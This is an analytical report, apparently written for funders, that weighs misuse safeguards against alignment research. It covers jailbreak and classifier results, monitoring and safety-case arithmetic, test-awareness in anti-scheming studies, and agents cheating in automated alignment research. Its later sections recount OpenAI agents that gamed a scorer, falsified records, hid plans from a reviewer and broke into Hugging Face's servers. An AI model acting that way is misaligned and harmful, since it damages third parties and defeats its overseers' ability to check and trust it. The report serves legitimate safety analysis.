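Testers can run an entire cyberattack on computers, and real attackers have already used AI. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, and said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Its members told Claude that it was working for a security firm and split the attack into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points.

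The damage was more modest than those percentages suggest, as the attackers got into only a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. The case shows that AI lets a capable group attack more organisations with fewer staff. It does not show that a beginner could break into a bank, and the attackers aimed to steal information, which is very different from switching off a power grid.

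Newer models are better at carrying out cyberattacks. In September 2026, The Next Web reported tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. In 29.2% of runs, an early version of GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%. Nobody had asked either model to carry out this attack, so the figures reflect both skill and a willingness to exceed instructions, which is an alignment problem. They also don't measure how much damage would follow in the real world, where victims can detect intruders and repair their software.

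Based on the evidence, cyber misuse appears to be a more immediate danger than biological misuse, but less harmful per incident. AI can also help defenders find weaknesses and fix them. It is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more, so a rise in attack ability is not by itself a reason to expect catastrophe.

### Whether there would be a warning

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that most misuse through an API would give society time to respond. He expects that causing harm comparable to more than ten million deaths through cybercrime or persuasion would take a very large number of requests, so people would notice the harm well before it reached that scale. Governments and companies could then heavily restrict access to powerful models. He thinks society would lose fairly little from these restrictions, because they would need to last less than ten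 years.

If he is right, a funder can spend less on preventing these harms in advance and more on detecting them and preparing to restrict access. The GTG-1002 campaign supports the first half of the argument. At its peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic noticed it, banned the accounts and told the victims.

In 2026, the US government showed that it was willing to act abruptly without waiting for a disaster. After concerns about a jailbreak, it used export-control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were US persons, so it had to restrict access for everyone.

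Other cases fit the argument less well. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* cites University of Cambridge research, published in July, on how Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes that included designing explosive devices. A group that spreads its requests across five companies shows each of them only part of what it is doing. Greenblatt also limits his argument to misuse through an API, so it doesn't cover attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, where no company sees their requests. His threshold for serious harm is also very high, so his argument that society would respond before ten million people died is much less reassuring about a cyberattack that kills thousands.

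Biology is the main exception. An attacker might need only a few hundred requests to plan a biological weapon, and these could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary questions of students and researchers. The first clear sign of misuse might then be an outbreak, by which point restricting access would no longer help. This is the best argument for building biological safeguards before anyone has proved they are necessary.

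Greenblatt accepts that biology is different but doubts that AI makes a catastrophic attack much more likely, because an attacker still has to work through physical trial and error and few reasonably competent people want to kill as many others as possible. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the biosecurity researcher David Manheim, who similarly says that “most people don’t want to do terrorism”. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that this protection depends on few people having both the desire to kill and the knowledge to do it, and he expects AI to give intelligence to malicious people of average ability.

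Greenblatt's doubts also rest on the idea that an attacker must know what to ask. Tests by David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has examined chatbots for AI companies, count against this. In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), he describes a chatbot that volunteered further steps in an attack and answered “questions that I hadn’t thought to ask it”. The companies reply that such answers repeat public information. Relman's experience suggests that AI can supply some of the planning that a poorly informed attacker lacks, but because he is an expert, it does not show that a beginner could have acted on the chatbot's answers.

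Another participant in the discussion with Greenblatt pointed out that if catastrophes are hard to cause, people should also worry less about misaligned AI. Greenblatt agreed only in part, because an escaped AI system could work for months on its own, raise money, recruit people and train them to run a laboratory, supplying the competence that a human terrorist lacks. On this view, the difficulty of laboratory work reduces the risk from misuse more than the risk from misalignment, so alignment should get a larger share of the money and staff.

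### What specialists expect

Some biosecurity specialists fear serious harm soon. Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety and a co-author of Zhang and colleagues' study, told the Irish Times that he and his colleagues expect a sudden jump in AI's biological abilities, like the jump in cyber abilities that came with Claude Mythos. He said this could potentially lead to “a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year”. He gave no probability, and he mentioned a major disruption of a commercial system as another possibility. In the same article, Relman said that scientists had not reached a consensus on the level of risk, but that they and policymakers were unprepared.

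Numerical forecasts are much lower. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how likely humans were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Respondents included specialists in biosecurity and virology, and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Their median answer was 0.3%. This figure covers laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, with or without AI, so misuse safeguards could prevent only part of the risk.

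The same people also forecast the result of the laboratory trial. Their median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists expected 40% and superforecasters 16%. The groups were too small to establish that virologists are worse forecasters, but the result is a reason not to defer to specialists just because they know the biology. After learning the outcome, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

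Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their estimates. If 25% of the people with AI succeeded and only 5% of the others did, the median forecast for an outbreak would be 0.7% a year, up from the original 0.3%. That increase of 0.4 percentage points is a rough ceiling on how much perfect safeguards on every model could reduce the annual risk in that case. The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for the success rate of people with AI was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

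Those predictions could be too low. The forecasters made them just after learning that they had overestimated the 2025 models, and Parry and colleagues note that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. Even so, Hausenloy's warning is not enough reason for a funder to treat an attack within a year as likely. A far lower probability can justify early spending on biological safeguards, because an attack could kill a great many people and might give no usable warning.

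An urgent risk also attracts other funders. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that a new AI Biosecurity Lab in the United Kingdom will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of that money will go to medical research, and some to preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. As the money arrives, the same level of risk justifies less additional spending by a foundation, unless it can pay for work that the lab and the companies will leave undone.

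## What more work on misuse safeguards achieves

Extra money for safeguards does good only if it makes an attack harder, however likely the attack is. To stop someone from using its model to help make a biological weapon, an AI company can keep the relevant knowledge out of the model, train the model to refuse, run a classifier that blocks the exchange, pay people to review suspicious conversations, and check customers' identities so that a ban is hard to escape. More money improves some of these safeguards far more than others.

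### What the model knows and what it refuses

A company can guard against misuse before anyone sends a request by removing documents about dangerous biology from the model's training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered text did no better than random guessing on some questions about knowledge related to biological threats, and kept nearly all their general knowledge. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for people in policy, adds that filtering took less than 1% more computing power. Even after the researchers trained the filtered models further on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, the models scored well below unfiltered ones.

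The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and nobody knows how well the result carries over to the largest models. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a search tool retrieves, and no defence tested held up against every combination of attacks. More money would pay for larger training runs and for biologists to decide which documents to remove. Few people work on this, so another researcher could make a noticeable difference.

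Filtering virology out of the training data also makes a model less useful to virologists. Ryan Greenblatt suggests a workaround in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current. An AI company would sell most customers the filtered model. It would train a second model on the removed material and offer it, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who had verified their identity.

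If the model knows the answer, the next obstacle is refusal training, which is weak by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that a Claude model without classifiers refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test.

Models do not automatically resist jailbreaks better as they become more capable, so funders have no reason to expect the next generation to solve the problem. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, cites data from an attack competition in which differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. Davies recalls that people had expected smarter models to recognise harmful requests unaided, but attributes most of the recent improvement to companies' spending on classifiers and extra training.

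### What classifiers have gained

In the test where the Claude model alone stopped 14% of attempts, adding classifiers raised the figure to over 95%. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of real customers' requests.

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier version and offered up to $15,000 for success. In more than 3,000 hours, none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most dangerous questions in a field. But that version refused far more requests than the later one, so neither version had both the 3,000-hour result and the 0.38% refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bounty programme did find one universal jailbreak.

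The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), compared four designs, including its own version of the 2025 one. It counted a serious failure whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures found | Failures per million attempts | Real requests refused |
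|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier screens first, larger one checks what it flags | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final 2026 design | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final design uses a probe to monitor the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. This reduces the added computation to roughly 1%, according to Anthropic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction is relative to the design in its table that uses the most computation. The reduction relative to the 2025 design is about 29-fold.

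The other gains are less certain. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the 2025 design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, and the fall from that baseline is about a third.

A single serious failure is also too few to establish a rate. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would find about four on average in 198,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks in the third design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The final design is probably at least as hard to break as the old one, and it is so much cheaper that a company has little financial reason to leave it off.

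Independent testing shows a larger improvement over a longer period. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological questions in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, though the Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

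Most of the protection from misuse safeguards goes to biology. Davies describes a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. An engineer who builds the first good classifier for a neglected kind of misuse will probably achieve more than one who further refines a biological classifier. However, the neglected kinds can be harder to police. In cybersecurity, for example, people who ask how to exploit a flaw are often trying to fix it as part of their job.

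### Catching the person instead of the request

A classifier can miss a dangerous request and the company can still catch the person who sent it, because most plans need many requests. Greenblatt expects a would-be bioterrorist to need hundreds of answers, and for his example he assumes 100. He supposes that the company can afford to have experts read the 0.1% of requests that its monitoring software rates most suspicious. If a skilled attacker disguises each request well enough to have only a 5% chance of landing in that group, the chance that reviewers see at least one is:

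1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 dangerous requests would still catch almost everyone whose project takes many such requests. If one detection is enough to end a project, the monitor doesn't have to be very accurate.

The result depends heavily on the 5% chance of detecting each request, and also on the number of requests. If the chance is 1% per request, the company catches the attacker only 63% of the time. Even at 5%, an attacker who needs only ten answers has a 60% chance of escaping detection. Greenblatt doubts that so few answers would help much with a biological weapon, but acknowledges that others may disagree.

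The chance that at least one attacker succeeds also rises with the number who try. If 200 people try independently and each has a 99.4% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. Greenblatt answers that the company would notice the first few. He proposes that once the FBI has more than three open investigations into customers, the company should either withdraw the biology model or make its monitoring much more reliable. If attackers come one at a time and the company catches each promptly, the chance that any of the first four succeeds is only about 2%. The rule gives much less protection if many people start at once.

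The most doubtful assumption is that each request carries an independent chance of detection. An average detection rate of 5% could mean that every request by every attacker has a 5% chance of being caught, in which case the company catches 99.4% of attackers. It could also mean that the monitor catches one attacker in twenty at the first request and always misses the other nineteen, because they have learned how to avoid detection. In that case, the company catches only 5% of attackers.

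To keep attackers from learning how to evade detection, Greenblatt would use several different monitors, vary which ones check a given request, and not tell users they have been flagged until the company bans them. Current classifiers conflict with this approach because when one blocks an answer, the user immediately learns that the attempt failed and can try something else. A company that blocks only the clearest cases and silently refers the rest to reviewers reveals less to attackers, but some harmful answers reach users before reviewers examine them.

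Extra staff help most directly with human review. Suppose a biology service receives a million requests a day. Reviewing 0.1% of them means reading 1,000, which would take about ten people a full day at five minutes per request. Doubling the staff would let the company read the most suspicious 0.2%, or read the same 0.1% more carefully. The reviewers need to know enough biology to recognise a disguised question, so they will cost far more than ordinary content moderators.

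One person who replied to Greenblatt estimated the cost of the alternative, having people read every request. A subscriber who sends ten requests a day sends 300 a month. At 15 seconds each, a reviewer would need an hour and a quarter to read them. That would cost $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour, out of a $20 subscription. The same person estimated that reading every Google search at a cent each would cost about $30 billion a year and wipe out two thirds of the profit from search.

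Greenblatt's critic used these figures to argue that companies need automated monitors that are hard to fool, since otherwise they must pay for human readers. Greenblatt agreed that better monitors would help but thought the available ones were probably good enough. Under his plan, people read between 0.01% and 1% of requests, so the $6.25 falls to about six cents even at the top of that range. The critic conceded that a 5% detection rate was probably achievable at the time but said nobody had publicly built or tested such a system. Later work on classifiers fills part of that gap, but it measures whether software blocks a request, not how often reviewers recognise an attacker.

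Detecting misuse does more to stop an attacker when the company has verified his identity. If each request has a 5% chance of being detected, an attacker who makes 100 requests can expect about five detections. If he can open a new account within a day of each ban, five bans delay him by less than a week. But if the company has checked his passport, the first detection can end the project and lead the police to him. For a company that already has good monitors, making it harder to open a second account may therefore achieve more than improving the monitors. The threat of prosecution does little to deter a group like GTG-1002, which works for a state.

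Greenblatt would protect against cybercrime differently, by having companies sample their traffic, estimate how much crime they are assisting, and tighten their rules if the total grows too large. Companies can't easily confine hacking ability to a separate model, because the same skill makes a model good at programming, and they may not be able to demand a passport from every programmer. But he thinks AI helps criminals mainly by making labour cheaper, so they would need something like 100,000 requests to do $100 million of damage, and a company doesn't need to catch each criminal early.

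### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

A company needs to know how much danger remains once all these layers are in place. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company might estimate this. The method, developed by researchers at Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, treats safeguards as a way to waste an attacker's time.

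First, the company pays a team of testers to get dangerous requests answered and records how long each success takes. A second team tests how hard it is to return after a ban, and the company adds that time to the total. Specialists then estimate how many people attempt an attack each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much harm a success would do:

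expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The company calculates the risk once without its model and once with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the risk that the model adds. Safeguards reduce this added risk by delaying attackers. An attacker who would reach a certain chance of success after t weeks with an unguarded model reaches it after t + E weeks if evading the safeguards takes E weeks.

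In a hypothetical case, an attacker needs 200 answers and can use 20 a week, so the work takes ten weeks. Half of all attackers would persist that long. If safeguards add 15 weeks and only a tenth of attackers would persist for 25, the number who finish falls by four fifths. Adding another five weeks would reduce that number much further if many of the remaining attackers would give up between weeks 25 and 30, but would have no effect if all of them would carry on for years.

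The seven hours that the UK AI Security Institute's expert needed would hardly deter anyone if added to a ten-week project. Classifiers can still reduce risk a good deal if beginners take far longer than experts, as the Institute expects, and if the company fixes each weakness before word of it spreads.

Safeguards need continuous repair. In the example, the company updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, pays a bounty for new jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a lone attacker could afford. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because attackers still needed time to use what they learned. A company that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time.

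The paper describes this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody has good data on how long would-be terrorists persist, so that estimate comes from expert judgement, which the forecasts of the 2025 laboratory trial showed can be far wrong. The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000. The model is hard to apply where a few answers are enough to do great harm, because safeguards can then waste little of an attacker's time and the company has little time to respond. Even so, a company that fills in the numbers can see whether its next hire should work on classifiers, bans or repairs, which it could not learn from a count of blocked attacks alone.

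### How far the gains reach

The evidence so far suggests that biological safeguards are tractable on one company's service. Targeted work raised the time an expert needs to bypass them from minutes to hours, and the safeguards now use little computing power.

The safeguards still block some legitimate scientists. A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but refusals don't fall evenly on customers. If one request in a hundred came from a life scientist and all the refusals fell on those requests, the system would block one in twenty of them. The real share is unknown, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A company could catch more attackers by accepting more of these errors, and it could reduce the harm to scientists by having staff vet laboratories and exempt them from the blocks.

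The industry as a whole is harder to protect, because an attacker can choose the service with the weakest safeguards. Davies reports that his team needs about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about five hours for others. If two companies sell equally capable models, raising the jailbreak time for the better-protected one from five hours to fifty does not stop an attacker who uses the other. Bringing the weaker company up to five hours would help much more, and the methods for doing so are already public. The obstacle is that company's unwillingness to spend the money, which another safeguards researcher at Anthropic can influence only indirectly.

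Careful companies may also lower their standards to match less careful competitors. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes the safety policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in August 2025. Each allowed the company to reconsider its protections if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without them. This makes sense for each company individually, but a single careless release could undo work at several firms.

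Open-weight models set a firmer limit on what this work can achieve, because their users can remove most of the safeguards. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates a lag of four to seven months for cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In longer simulated attacks, it matched the older Opus 4.5.

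The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly slowed the testers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, which later became the leading open-weight model, also helped with offensive cyber work without refusing.

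Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models on those tasks. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its estimate may not hold for the large jump in cyber ability that closed models made in April 2026, and that it does not cover biology. If open-weight models take much longer to catch up on the most dangerous abilities, safeguards on closed models are worth more.

Thieves could end the delay sooner by stealing the newest closed model. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that in August 2025 Anthropic claimed to be protected against organised cybercrime groups, but its standard left out many employees who could get access to the systems that handle the weights. The post calls xAI's security claims very implausible and concludes that no company was on track to keep out a determined state. A state that steals a model could sell its copy or lose control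 of it, even if it does not intend to give it to terrorists. Security is expensive and far from solved, so an engineer who can work on it will probably reduce misuse more by doing so than by improving a classifier that already works.

Overall, then, safeguards on closed models mostly delay misuse. Suppose every company had perfect safeguards, nobody stole any weights, and open-weight models caught up after six months. If attacks using a particular ability were spread evenly over the three years after closed models gained it, the safeguards would stop one sixth of them. That is far below the three quarters needed to justify an equal share for misuse work in the invented comparison with alignment.

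That calculation undervalues the delay if people use it well. The UK AI Security Institute calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can fix software and governments can prepare. Attackers would also always be using a model some months old, which matters a great deal in a year when abilities jump. But if nobody strengthens any other defence during a six-month delay, the attacks are only postponed.

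Biological safeguards can therefore fairly be called tractable on a single company's service, and across the industry if every leading company agrees to pay for them. Misuse as a whole is not tractable, at least until filtering or some similar method works on large open-weight models. A company that sells a dangerous model should still pay for good safeguards, and it has commercial reasons to do so. A foundation can do more by funding work that companies have less reason to fund, such as research on filtering, whose results any developer could use, and independent tests of which services are easiest to abuse.

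## What more work on alignment achieves, and whether the problem is still in the future

Testers can judge a misuse safeguard by timing how long an expert takes to break it. Alignment research has no comparable measure, because what matters most is how a system behaves when nobody is checking it, and any test is a form of checking. Funders will therefore find it hard to tell what additional spending on alignment research has achieved.

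### Why good test results can mislead

If a model can recognise tests, a training method that only makes it better at recognising them can look like a success. For example, a hypothetical model might break its rules in 10% of jobs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will measure a rate of 5%. If more training teaches it to recognise nine tests in ten, they will measure 1%, even though it still breaks its rules in 10% of customers' jobs.

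OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, met this difficulty in a September 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tried the models in more than 180 situations unlike those in the training. The o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

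The difficulty remains. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it.

Checking an AI system's work is also hard, and a mistake in checking can make the system worse. Developers train models by rewarding results that pass a check, so a model that fools the check learns to do it again. OpenAI found an example when it reviewed its training records in the summer of 2026. It had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but the agent got into the place where the original was stored and handed in a copy. The copy matched perfectly, so the grading software gave the reward. A person who read the agent's steps would have caught this, but nobody can read the steps of millions of training attempts. On harder work,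 such as a proposal for a new training method, an expert might read every step and still miss the error.

A method that works today may also fail on stronger models. Researchers can experiment only on existing models, and they cannot test whether a method prevents a week-long deception on a model that cannot plan for a week. So nobody has measured how tractable alignment is, and the 5% and 10% in the invented comparison with misuse are guesses.

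### Ten failures and 28 researchers

More effort clearly helps with alignment failures that are easy to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that existing tests could measure and had AI agents do the research. The failures were deception, seeking power, going along with a user's false beliefs, obeying jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in a document, inventing facts, social bias, leaking private information, hiding uncertainty, and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the user wanted.

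For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and receive a score from a separate program. Then it tried again. Each test result measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one the training had closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

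Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean. If a method closed 64% of the gap on one test and 4% on another, the ordinary average would be 34%, but the geometric mean would be 16%. A method that left any test unimproved scored zero, so an agent could not score well by improving on only one. Chen and colleagues also found that improvements from training against only one test did not carry over to others.

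For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. It worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and it did better than the untrained model in nearly all the simulated conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had written about at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

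The comparison favored the agents. The people had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues do not treat the two results as directly comparable. Another of their findings is harder to dismiss. The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction.

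The agents were also cheap. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the chips for training. One idea from a human cost up to $1,200, at $150 an hour.

In a further experiment on whether success carries over to stronger models, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the capability index that Chen and colleagues used. The experiment shows that a model can help to align one slightly stronger than itself, but it provides little evidence about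 far stronger models, and nobody tested whether the gains last through further training on other tasks.

### Whether automated research replaces researchers

If a thousand dollars buys 150 attempts at reducing deception, a foundation has little reason to pay another person to think of the next one. But people are still needed for other parts of the research. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people chose the failures and the tests, and built the separate scoring program that prevented the agents from accessing the unseen test.

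Those precautions were necessary. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system reviewing it. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating, but these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

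In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set aside sabotage and ask what could go wrong even if the agents doing alignment research are honest. Many questions in this research have no clear score, such as whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe. If agents make the same kind of mistake throughout their work and the people reviewing it share the blind spot, the conclusion will look convincing and be wrong. A company that wrongly believes it has solved alignment will then release a model it could have held back had it known of the failure.

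People are therefore still needed to decide what to measure, build tests that a model cannot easily recognise, and find errors in research that looks finished. These jobs become more urgent as automation spreads, because the same kind of agent can speed up work on model capabilities, where feedback is usually quicker. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will fall behind, because the hardest failures may appear only in agents that work for days, so each experiment will also take days. A funder who expects this should pay for people who can build and run such tests now, while the agents are still weak enough to check.

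### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test that OpenAI thought it had sealed off from the internet. The incident weakens the case some people make for putting off alignment research, which is that general agents are still years away and so there is time to recruit.

Two detailed accounts appeared in late August. One is OpenAI's own technical report, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt is the Redwood Research researcher whose views on misuse appear above. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. When they write that an agent "believed" something,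 they are relying on its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

The trouble began in training on 8 May, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet but had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a service that let OpenAI's agents install software packages. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents were also using the service to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this activity.

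On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff on duty traced it to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, erasing the messages, and resumed testing the next day.

The test was ExploitGym, which gives an agent a program with a known flaw that it must use to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

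Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these found that it could create folders in the rebuilt Artifactory and that other agents could read the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. In the end, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

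Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting these flags would have earned them a perfect score. They held back because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not installed such a check, but hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to fool it.

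One agent with a large budget coordinated much of the work. It assigned others to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, or interfere with the scoring. Some agents about to run out of budget agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results but give the others information.

The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal its files, including passwords. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their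 task, but reasoned that it would help their peers.

According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator access to a connected group of machines. Early on 12 July, most of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day and disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

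OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. The day before, agents in another test, running on a different internal model, had found signing keys that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory. They used the keys to regain administrator access, and agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, which set off an alarm.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had the answer and were trying to make it look honestly earned. Early coverage made the motive sound simpler than this. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test.

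People struggled to check the investigation itself. The records were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, analyse most of them, and it wrote more than a thousand pages. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and its analysis tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The investigators caught these errors but expect that they missed others. They could not question the internal model that did most of the hacking, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their account. The main sequence of events is reasonably certain because OpenAI and Hugging Face reconstructed much of it separately, but the agents' motives are less certain.

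### A failure of containment or of alignment

On one reading, OpenAI ran a badly built test in a poorly isolated environment. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in any of the company's attempts, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials, which they used to leave each other messages. Its staff had also seen the warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

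OpenAI's later experiments support this reading. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software its customers use, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. If that is right, the remedy is better tasks, stronger isolation and people who act on alarms. Any competent engineering company can provide these, and OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to do so.

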